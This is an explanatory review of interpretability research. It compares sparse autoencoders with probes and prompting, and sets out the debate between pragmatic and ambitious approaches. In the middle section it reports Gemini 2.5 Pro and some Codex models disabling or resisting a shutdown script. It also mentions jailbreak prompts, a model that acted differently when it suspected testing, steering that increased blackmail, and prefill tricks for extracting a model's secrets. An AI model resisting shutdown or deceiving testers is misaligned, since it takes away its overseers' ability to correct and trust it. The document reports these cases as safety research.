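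A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, and might learn one feature for anger and another for capital letters. A classifier that used only the anger feature should keep working on texts where anger and capitals don't occur together. Steering should also improve, because researchers could make a model angrier without making it write in capitals. If a model stored its knowledge of dangerous pathogens in a few features, developers could switch those off and leave the rest of its knowledge of biology intact.

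### Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of the first of these hopes. They wanted to detect harmful user requests, including ones unlike those in the training data.

The classifiers were trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations for 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's refusals, such as an instruction to play a role. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as questions about how many words a dangerous request contained. The 3,850 prompts in the main test came from other datasets and used other tricks, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a request.

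The baseline, a linear probe, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones (guessing scores 0.5). No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training prompts. A classifier that combined about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

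They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. Its score was only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had therefore lost some information that matters mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the features did badly. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have missed some of those concepts. The autoencoder may also have features for misleading patterns, and a classifier with few features can rely on those as easily as on the right ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, found that autoencoder features do pick up shortcuts in the training data.

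The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for telling the two groups apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the correction.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing autoencoders on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They also tried scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, where they expected autoencoders to have an advantage. Autoencoders beat simpler methods on some datasets, but not on average in any of these conditions. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising early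 results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They could even find flaws in datasets without using an autoencoder, by reading the texts that most activate a linear probe.

Google DeepMind's team then stopped prioritizing research on improving sparse autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. The harmful-prompt test would not have been enough on its own, but other groups had found similar failures. The few successes against proper baselines mostly involved simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a search pattern used in programming). In an exchange with Samuel Marks of Anthropic, Nanda wrote that if the method were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

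### What reconstruction scores failed to show

For much of 2024, the team judged autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. In its December 2025 statement on pragmatic interpretability, it says it now thinks this greatly slowed its progress. It says that in the first six months it learned little about its original question, whether autoencoders could turn any activation into something people can read. New designs kept improving the score, but nobody could say what a lower error meant in practice or how low it had to be. The team learned far more from tasks where the autoencoder could fail, such as detecting harmful prompts.

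Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* how misleading the score can be. They made artificial activations by adding up about 20 features at a time from a list of 3,200, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. They also gave each autoencoder the correct number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs they tested explained 71 percent of the variance in the activations. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss rare concepts, which may be the ones a safety team needs.

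They then trained autoencoders on real language models while restricting some parts to random values. If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, these versions should do badly.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | With restricted random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
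| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The experiment is better evidence against the tests than against the autoencoders, because the "random" features were not fully random in every version. In one version, training could move each feature's direction away from its random start, as long as the dot product of the two unit directions stayed at 0.8 or more. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, training could still add a perpendicular component of length up to 0.6, which may be enough to make a feature useful.

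### Steering and removing knowledge

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), follows the user's instruction (i) and reads as fluent English (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a model gets no credit for writing about the Golden Gate Bridge when the user asked for a recipe.

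Prompting scored 0.894 on average, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, scored 0.615. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. They also did worse at detecting concepts, with an AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.942 for the simple difference between two averages.

Wu and colleagues cautioned that the labels on the autoencoder features might be partly to blame. If a feature labelled "baseball" represents something else, steering with it will fail even if a good baseball feature exists. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling features with the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, looking for features that were active on most posts with a tag and on few others. With these labels, steering came close to LoRA's score on several forums but remained behind prompting.

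This shows that bad labels explain a good part of the original result. But the comparison was easier for the autoencoder in two ways. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one for all, and Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Their result therefore shows that some features steer well, but a developer who needs a particular concept may not find a feature for it.

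*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports that steering with an autoencoder's sparse features beat steering with ordinary directions on five of six levels of a scale of educational difficulty. Some margins were tiny, such as 1.399 against 1.389 on AxBench's scoring.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) provides the clearest case so far of an interpretability tool beating prompting. The model had to ask one question about a topic, and the aim was to control which of seven types of question it asked, such as a question about evidence, causes or alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, autoencoder steering produced the intended type more often than a prompt instruction did for five of the seven types. The steering used example questions of each type, at least 10,000 in the main experiment. Morise also tried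 34 combinations of settings (17 steering strengths and two values of another parameter) and reports the best result that met a minimum standard of fluency. A similar search through 34 wordings of the prompt might have narrowed the gap. The result still shows that prompting doesn't always win, even for something as easy to put into words as the type of a question.

There is less evidence on removing knowledge from models. Smith and colleagues cite disappointing results from Farrell and colleagues, who tried to use autoencoders to remove knowledge related to biosecurity. But Orgad and colleagues list a 2025 autoencoder method by Ashuach and colleagues, which permanently removes concepts, as work with demonstrated practical value.

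### Finding things nobody specified

In all these comparisons, someone names the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains why autoencoders lose. When researchers can name a concept, they can collect examples of it and train a probe, or ask for it in a prompt. An autoencoder is also at a disadvantage as a classifier because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. But a probe for a named concept can't produce a list of candidate concepts when researchers don't know what they are looking for.

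In one of their examples, researchers want to know what makes people click on news headlines, so they look for autoencoder features that predict clicks and have a language model describe them. One of these features may turn out to be "surprise", a familiar concept that nobody has to suggest beforehand.

Google DeepMind's team agrees that autoencoders are good for this, and cites features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing named in the prompt. Researchers found that steering with such features affects whether the model says it doesn't know the answer. Some direction with this effect would be easy to find, but these features are more interesting because the search for them made no reference to refusing to answer.

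Simpler methods have caught up in some of these cases too. Marks, who led the hidden-objective audit at Anthropic, notes that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline for the audit. In the test by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, access to sparse autoencoders didn't help Claude predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Peng and colleagues make a good argument that autoencoders should have an advantage in discovery, but few studies have measured it. A fair test would give two groups the same time and computing power, one with an autoencoder and one without, and count how many of their discoveries hold up on new data.

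### When the chain of thought is enough

Researchers sometimes don't need to examine a model's internals. Google DeepMind's team found this when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled its shutdown script partway through a set of maths problems, even when its instructions included "please let us shut you down".

This behaviour looks like self-preservation, and a team that specialises in model internals might have searched for a corresponding feature. But such methods take a lot of resources on a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the researchers started by reading its chain of thought. They stopped after finding signs of confusion there and getting the model to comply every time with a clearer prompt.

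That was enough to show how to make this model comply, but the new prompt doesn't fully distinguish confusion from self-preservation, because a model with a weak tendency to protect itself might also obey a clear instruction. Researchers could check by giving the model two conflicting instructions unrelated to shutdown. If it favoured the maths problems just as often, confusion would be the better explanation.

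The explanation may also not hold for other models. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The Google DeepMind team suspects that models trained heavily on programming treat the script as another puzzle to solve, but couldn't investigate because it has no access to the models' internals.

Reading and rewriting the text works best when a model writes down what matters and researchers can test their guess by changing the prompt. This is harder with a model that suspects it is being tested, because it is hard to write a test the model can't recognise. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers steered the model instead, and a simple direction was enough to do this. The Google DeepMind team says it can't think of another method that it would expect to work better in that case.

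### How much of the field's work gets used?

The record beyond sparse autoencoders is also mixed. Mosbach and colleagues found in their citation study that most citations of interpretability papers weren't for a practical change. Orgad and colleagues report that the papers mainly influenced how people think.

Citations are an imperfect measure of use. An engineer who puts a probe into a product may never write a paper about it, and a change in how people think can lead to a tool years later. In 2021, for example, Geva and colleagues proposed that a language model's neuron layers work like a memory that looks up stored values. They suggested no specific application, but other researchers later used the idea to develop ways of editing facts in a model. A comparison with how often papers in other parts of machine learning are cited for a practical change would also help, since most citations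 in any field may be for background.

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability work by whether it is "actionable", meaning that it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability. They rate work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how exactly a paper specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions for carrying it out. Validation is how well the evidence shows that the action helps.

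| | Little evidence that it helps | Good evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Vague or no action** | The indirect-object circuit, ACDC | – |
| **Exact action** | Proposals for checking what a scientific model has learned | Editing facts in a model, teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters |

They accept that work in the top left gave others something to build on, but they think too little of it moves out, and they blame incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing an application, and those who do show one risk having reviewers dismiss it as "merely engineering". Other areas of machine learning also reward novelty, but a new method there usually has to beat established benchmarks, and interpretability has few that everyone accepts.

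As evidence, they report that 21.8 percent of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. The figure is hard to interpret, because papers from the rest of the field would probably do worse than those submitted to a workshop on practical use, but a single reviewer was enough to flag a paper. If three reviewers read each paper and each independently flagged 8 percent, about 22 percent of papers (1 − 0.92³) would have at least one flag. Most reviewers may therefore have had no such complaint about most papers.

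Orgad and colleagues also criticise researchers for "grading on a curve", or comparing interpretability methods only with one another. They want to know, for instance, whether steering with an autoencoder makes a model refuse harmful requests more reliably than a well-written prompt or a little fine-tuning would.

### Is the comparison fair to young methods?

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train models specifically to follow instructions and have invested far less in steering. This doesn't matter to someone who just needs a method that works today. But steering can also test what a feature does, which prompting can't. If strengthening a feature makes a model write about baseball, that is causal evidence that the feature has something to do with baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen think autoencoders are useful for research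 for this reason, although they describe steering as controlled damage, which makes it less suitable for products.

Marks objects to Google DeepMind's harmful-prompt test on other grounds. He thinks that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into concepts people understand might not give classifiers that work better on unfamiliar prompts. The test was about whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Another comment in the same discussion adds that a model's concept may differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. If so, a probe trained on those labels will do better on the test, even if the autoencoder has found the concept the model uses.

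Nanda replies that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against autoencoders if they fail at it where probes succeed. He would have accepted slightly worse performance from the autoencoder, but the large gap suggested to him that it had failed to find the right concepts.

Marks would prefer tests in which people use what they understand about the features. His example is a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. His team read the labels of the relevant autoencoder features and switched off those related to gender. They needed no examples that separated gender from occupation, which most other methods would require. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive but thinks the approach could still matter where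 no such shortcut exists. A reader doubted that this would come up often, since a team willing to put so much work into interpretability could collect better data instead.

Orgad and colleagues say it would be premature to write off a field whose objects of study have existed in their present form for only about five years. That is a reason to repeat the comparisons with simpler methods as interpretability methods improve, but not to omit them. Researchers can also judge a new method by a lower standard than beating the baselines. Smith and colleagues would have been encouraged if autoencoders had come close to the baselines while working in a substantially different way, since methods that make different mistakes can be worth combining. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on their classification tasks by adding autoencoders to groups of other classifiers, but found no way of doing so that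 consistently beat the groups without them.

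## Should researchers aim for full understanding or for useful partial results?

Google DeepMind's team took the poor results of sparse autoencoders as one reason to stop aiming for full understanding, while others still think it is the better aim. Nearly everyone in the dispute wants some work on both full understanding and useful partial results, but they disagree about which needs more researchers now. Much of that disagreement depends on how likely researchers are to reach full understanding before very powerful AI is developed.

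### Google DeepMind's case for partial results

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 debate, one participant argued that existing work explained too little of models' performance to be close to full success, and so was probably far from useful too. Two years later, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* rejected that inference. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, researchers understood the model very incompletely but still found misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed.

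The team suspects that a network has some clear structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which also matter for performance. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but very little on the rules of thumb. If the team is right, a complete explanation would take a great deal more work on the rules of thumb, and many practical tasks may not need an explanation that complete.

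Because researchers easily fool themselves, the team wants each project to face a test it can fail. The team starts with a goal for future systems, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested, and looks for a proxy task on today's models. A proxy is good only if success on it would change the researchers' minds about their progress. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering, and develop something new only if these fail. Each layer of complexity adds settings to tune and places for bugs, which is a burden when working with the largest models.

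Researchers may also explore without a proxy task, but the team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a line of research is working. Anyone who wants to continue without a proxy task after that should set one more deadline, and by then should have evidence that makes sense outside interpretability. For instance, showing that an autoencoder feature labelled "evaluation awareness" has a causal effect is weaker evidence than showing that steering with a vector made from prompts about evaluation increases blackmail.

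A project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin shows how this can work. They compared a model trained to reason step by step with the model it was made from, and found that the two mostly predicted the same next word. They differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the original model continued fairly well, so perhaps it could already backtrack but often didn't do so at the right time. To test this, they let the original model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

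Nanda's team also expects curiosity-driven basic science to get more than its share of effort, because many researchers find it most appealing. The evidence for this is weak. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, whereas Wiblin counts hundreds in the whole field. But the review's category is loose enough to include the philosopher David Chalmers, and Nanda's team admits it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

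The team's own essay also contains a good counterexample to the two-week limit. Lindsey's group at Anthropic finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research. The group started steering Sonnet 4.5 because the researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Another project began with the question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. Only later did they arrive at testable questions, such as whether holding the direction at a high value makes a model harder to jailbreak.

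Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's group has great judgement about which findings to pursue, and is likely to find something by chance because it is often among the first to examine a new frontier model. That is plausible, but it means the limit suits some teams much better than others.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI published a personal reply to the trend, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), four days after Google DeepMind's essay. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out values. Each experiment yields a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's state as it runs, discovers many wrong assumptions. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to expose wrong assumptions about models in the same way, especially on questions that behaviour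 can't settle, such as whether a model is scheming against its developers.

One commenter answered that a plan for better debugging would look quite different from a plan to understand everything. The investigation of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents partly supports both the commenter and Gao. Researchers learned most from editing transcripts, as the commenter might expect, but they couldn't determine what the model privately believed, which is the kind of question Gao has in mind.

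Gao's second argument is that future AI will probably look very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know which changes would break it. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works, for example, doesn't know when it will break again.

A comment on Google DeepMind's essay gives the example of writing the first words of a model's answer for it, such as "My secret plan is", which can sometimes get the model to reveal a secret. This may work only because current models don't check for the trick, so the commenter suggests testing it on a model that researchers have deliberately taught about it.

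Nanda and colleagues expect that, if dangerous systems arrive soon, the first ones will look fairly similar to today's language models. They add that much existing mechanistic work doesn't transfer well to different models either. Knowing every circuit in GPT-2 Small, for example, wouldn't necessarily help with a model that works through long chains of thought and uses other software. They recommend that people who expect a very different kind of AI study topics that have stayed relevant across several designs, such as superposition.

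Another commenter gives a different argument for Gao's side. Pragmatic methods tend to produce a signal, such as a probe's reading, which developers then use to improve the model. The more they optimize the model against this signal, the more they encourage it to hide what the signal measures. If they understood the cause of a problem, they could fix that directly and wouldn't have to optimize against the signal as much.

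Gao agrees with Nanda's team that a field needs good feedback, but thinks ambitious work already has it. Researchers can measure how much performance drops when they replace real activations with ones simulated from their explanations, or when they leave only a circuit running. Every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and gradually make them harder. Gao concedes that this creates an incentive problem, because a circuit that passes a harder test doesn't look any more impressive in a paper.

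Researchers have made progress of this kind. The indirect-object circuit contained 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. OpenAI's circuits in sparse models can explain behaviours that Gao considers roughly as complex with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison overstates the progress, because OpenAI built the sparse models to be easy to read. Gao hopes to reach a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, the small 2018 forerunner of ChatGPT's models, and then use what researchers learn from it to make an interpretable GPT-2.

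Nanda's team would ask what a better score allows anyone to do. Reconstruction error also had room to improve, but the team learned little from improving it. Gao's tests are closer to what people mean by an explanation, but a similar question applies to them. In the test on a Qwen model, for example, neuron descriptions undid 73 percent of the damage, but nobody has shown which safety question can be answered at 73 percent that couldn't be answered at 50.

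### Can a person hold all of a model's detail?

The commenter who questioned the debugging analogy also doubts that people can fully understand a model, and considers three versions of that goal. In the first, a person can answer any question about the model without handing the question to another system. But the world is very detailed, AI models learn much of that detail, and no person can know it all.

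In the second version, the person can take as long as necessary and look up only the relevant parts. To be sure of an answer, they would still have to rule out any other structure in the model that makes it wrong. For example, an engineer might trace a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack to one circuit without knowing that a second circuit overrides it when the request is in Welsh.

The third version aims only for good but inconclusive arguments. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make even such arguments difficult in practice. The commenter adds that someone who has lowered their goal this far might as well call the work pragmatic.

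This is a strong objection if full understanding means that one person understands the network. It is weaker against the Alignment Research Center's standard, under which an explanation lets researchers calculate a network's accuracy from its parameters. A computer could do that calculation without anyone holding the whole explanation in mind, though people would then have to trust a result they couldn't follow.

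A mathematician in the same discussion suggested that researchers might find a good explanation for each small region of the data but no single explanation for all of it. They would then need to know which region a new input belonged to before relying on what they had learned.

### Did the field favour the mechanistic approach too much from the start?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the problem long predates sparse autoencoders. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) compares AI models to the weather and the brain. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up what each neuron contributed. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences played a part.

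They also see a conflict between detail and brevity. The parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work comfortably with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far simpler. Any summary that short will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

A paragraph is an unreasonably strict limit, though, since engineers maintain programs with millions of lines of code that none of them has read in full. The argument about rare cases is stronger, but it also applies to the pragmatic approach, since a probe that works on typical prompts may fail on unusual ones.

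Hendrycks and Hiscott add several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried another dataset. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involved in one task, but the team's explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to put fewer resources into mechanistic work, though not to end it.

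They prefer to start from patterns across many neurons, as in representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Later results support this preference more than they support the verdict on how useful mechanistic research has been. The probes that Google runs on Gemini and the directions that revealed Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour use such patterns and don't need circuits. But Potts argues that mechanistic findings have been useful elsewhere, for example when the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models.

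In the comments on Google DeepMind's essay, Hendrycks wrote that the poor results were "entirely foreseeable" and that he had left interpretability out of a list of safety problems in 2021. He blamed a culture of "genius worship", giving Olah as his example, and was surprised by how many readers disagreed. Poor results don't settle whether the early investment was a mistake, because research with a one-in-five chance of a very large benefit can be worth funding even though it will probably fail.

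### Can researchers plan a breakthrough?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to how Nanda's team chooses its projects. He argued that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will help. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. In his view, considering only plans that should work within ten years would have made things worse by creating a sense of scarcity and tension.

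Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes a similar argument with the story of Galileo. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were grinding their finest glass into spectacle lenses. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to improve the telescope from threefold to twentyfold magnification, and the Venetian senators, who saw its military value, doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no military use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau, who runs an academic lab, believes that AI offers a similar opportunity because it gives scientists a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart. They can use it to study what thinking and belief are, even if the answers have no practical use.

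A reader pointed out that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been interested in whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised story is closer to the advice of Nanda's team to explore where something important is likely to turn up. Stories about Newton, Darwin and Galileo are also a biased sample, because people seldom write about explorers who found nothing.

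Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected work may produce the most important insights, but disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They describe the two-week limit as a point for researchers to decide consciously whether to continue. A researcher can also keep the same hard problem and try a different approach every two weeks. This is reasonable for problems that can be divided into short attempts, but the team concedes that some research, such as developing new network designs, needs longer.

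Rohin Shah, who leads AI safety work at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from small improvements. Ngo clarified that the objection was to a shortage of science, and that engineering can also reduce risk if people are lucky. Ngo also fears that pragmatic projects will drift from their original goals. For example, a team might set out to stop models from behaving differently when they are being tested, but end up mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

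Another commenter doubted that encouraging curiosity is safe, since it drove much of the AI progress that people now worry about. Ngo answered that AI researchers had stopped trying to understand cognition when they turned to scaling up models and improving results that were easier to measure.

### Can metrics crowd out understanding?

The same worry about easy measurements applies to proxy tasks. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes two standards for judging a project: whether it taught people something true about a model, and whether it improved a chosen result. Research on a model's internals takes more effort than prompting, yet under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with prompting on results. Yogesh expects the second standard to gradually replace the first, so that projects continue because they beat a baseline and nobody asks what they explained. The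 main example is natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions can be useful even though nobody can tell which part of an activation produced them.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach but warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. Nanda's team gives its own example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would get a perfect score on a test made up of such admissions but miss a careful liar. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

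It also says that a proxy task can test understanding directly, as the search for a planted objective did. When a project aims to explain something, a correct and non-obvious prediction is enough, and beating a baseline matters less. This answers Yogesh in principle, but only if reviewers and managers accept such predictions as success. Ambitious research can have the same problem, as the long pursuit of better reconstruction scores showed.

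### Steinhardt's third route

In December 2025, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers who introduced LatentQA, proposed a middle way between the two positions, which is to train an AI assistant to do the interpreting. He thinks pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how a network builds complicated computations out of simpler ones, and that the ambitious approach is very indirect and its goal may be impossible.

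Researchers first choose a task that the assistant can do well only by learning something important about another model's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or finding the neurons that switch a behaviour off. They then train the assistant on a very large amount of data. They also have to make what it learns available to people, for instance by forcing the information through a short list of concepts, as Predictive Concept Decoders do.

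In Steinhardt's view, this approach is ambitious because, with enough data, a large enough assistant should come to understand the model completely. It is also pragmatic because people can often check the assistant's answers by experiment. Unlike a team of human analysts, the assistant can also improve with more computing power.

However, the assistant's understanding isn't the same as a person's. In the Predictive Concept Decoder experiments, predictions kept improving with more training after the concepts had stopped becoming easier to read. Steinhardt suggests rewarding assistants for how well people do with their help, with a language model standing in for the people during training. That could improve the explanations, but it could also teach an assistant to be convincing. His proposal to have assistants make claims that people can test is a better safeguard, at least for claims that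 are easy enough to test.

### How likely does full understanding have to be?

The choice between full understanding and partial results depends on a few estimates, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that full understanding is worth 100 if it arrives in time and nothing otherwise, while partial work is certain to be worth 20. "In time" can mean before models reach an overwhelming level of power, as Amodei hoped in 2025. If the chance of success is p, aiming for full understanding is worth 100 × p on average, so it breaks even with partial work when p is 20 percent.

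To estimate p, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that full understanding is possible at all. If it is, each year of research has a 5 percent chance of achieving it. After n years,

p = 0.6 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

Ambitious work is the better option if the deadline is ten years away, when p is 24 percent, but partial work is better if it is five years away, when p is 14 percent. Nanda's team gives substantial weight to very capable AI arriving within two to five years of its 2025 essay, which helps explain its choice.

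AI labour can reverse the result. One of Gao's commenters thinks full understanding could plausibly arrive in time, partly because AI may do much of the work. The commenter says a research direction should count as promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. Suppose AI triples the speed of research after two years. A five-year deadline then allows 2 + 3 × 3 = 11 years' worth of work at today's speed.

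| Illustrative case | Years' worth of research | Chance of success in time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year deadline, no help from AI | 10 | 24% |
| Five-year deadline, no help from AI | 5 | 14% |
| Five-year deadline, AI triples the speed after two years | 11 | 26% |
| The same, but AI speeds up only half of the work | 6.5 | 17% |
| AI triples the speed of all the work, but the deadline moves to four years | 8 | 20% |

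The fourth case matters because, as Chenhao Tan says in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. If half of the work still takes as long as before, tripling the speed of the other half makes research only 1.5 times as fast. In the last case, the AI systems that help with interpretability also help build more powerful AI, so the deadline comes sooner.

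The break-even chance also depends on the other assumptions. If AI labour also raises the value of partial work from 20 to 30, it rises to 30 percent. But a failed attempt at full understanding may still produce something useful, as the work on sparse autoencoders produced a tool for discovery. If such by-products are worth 10, with partial work still worth 20, the break-even chance falls to about 11 percent, found by solving 100p + 10(1 − p) = 20.

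### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these inputs are questions of fact. Researchers will eventually learn whether networks have an explanation people can use, how much AI speeds up the work, and whether today's simple methods still work on later models. Nanda said in the interview with Wiblin that the most ambitious vision was probably dead, while Gao thinks it may turn out to be impossible but is worth a large bet. Evidence could bring their views closer. For example, Nanda should become more optimistic if circuits from sparse models explained a commercial model. Gao should become less optimistic if every stricter test still gave a score of zero after years of work.

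Evidence can't settle how much understanding is worth for its own sake. Bau would value an account of what thinking is even if it came too late to make AI safer. He also thinks expanding human knowledge is a more important goal for interpretability than detecting deception, and cites the study in which researchers taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters. Someone who shares these values would place some value on full understanding even after the deadline, which lowers the break-even chance in the calculation, as useful leftovers do.

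Ngo and Shah may also differ in how they treat the risk of doing harm. Ngo wants work that reliably does good and is unsure whether much of the engineering work in AI safety helps or harms. Shah accepts that almost any work might backfire but expects the total effect to reduce risk substantially. Shah noted that if Ngo would give up an expected benefit to avoid the chance of doing harm, they disagree about how to make decisions, not about whether the work helps on average.

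The field can divide its researchers between the two aims. Suppose full understanding is worth 100, and all the researchers together could achieve either a 20 percent chance of it or partial results worth 20. Suppose also that half of them could achieve three-quarters as much on either aim, since the first people to join a project usually add more than the last. An even split would then give a 15 percent chance of full understanding and partial results worth 15. Even if full understanding would make the partial results worthless, the average value is 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 15, or about 28, compared with 20 for either aim alone.

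Both sides say they want a mixture of ambitious and pragmatic work. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that safety needs "a portfolio of different things", and his team calls reverse engineering one bet among several. The commenter who considers full human understanding unattainable still wants most of the ambitious research to continue, partly because it may apply better to very different AI systems. The commenter who hopes for AI labour thinks pragmatic interpretability is "great" but doesn't want the field to abandon ambitious work.

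Nanda's team and Gao still disagree about how to judge the ambitious part of the research. Nanda's team wants to judge it by its results on practical tasks, like everything else, while Gao wants stricter tests of whether an explanation is complete. OpenAI's circuit for closing quotation marks does well by Gao's standard, because it is small and people can check every link. It has achieved little so far by Nanda's standard, because closing quotation marks was not a practical problem that needed solving.
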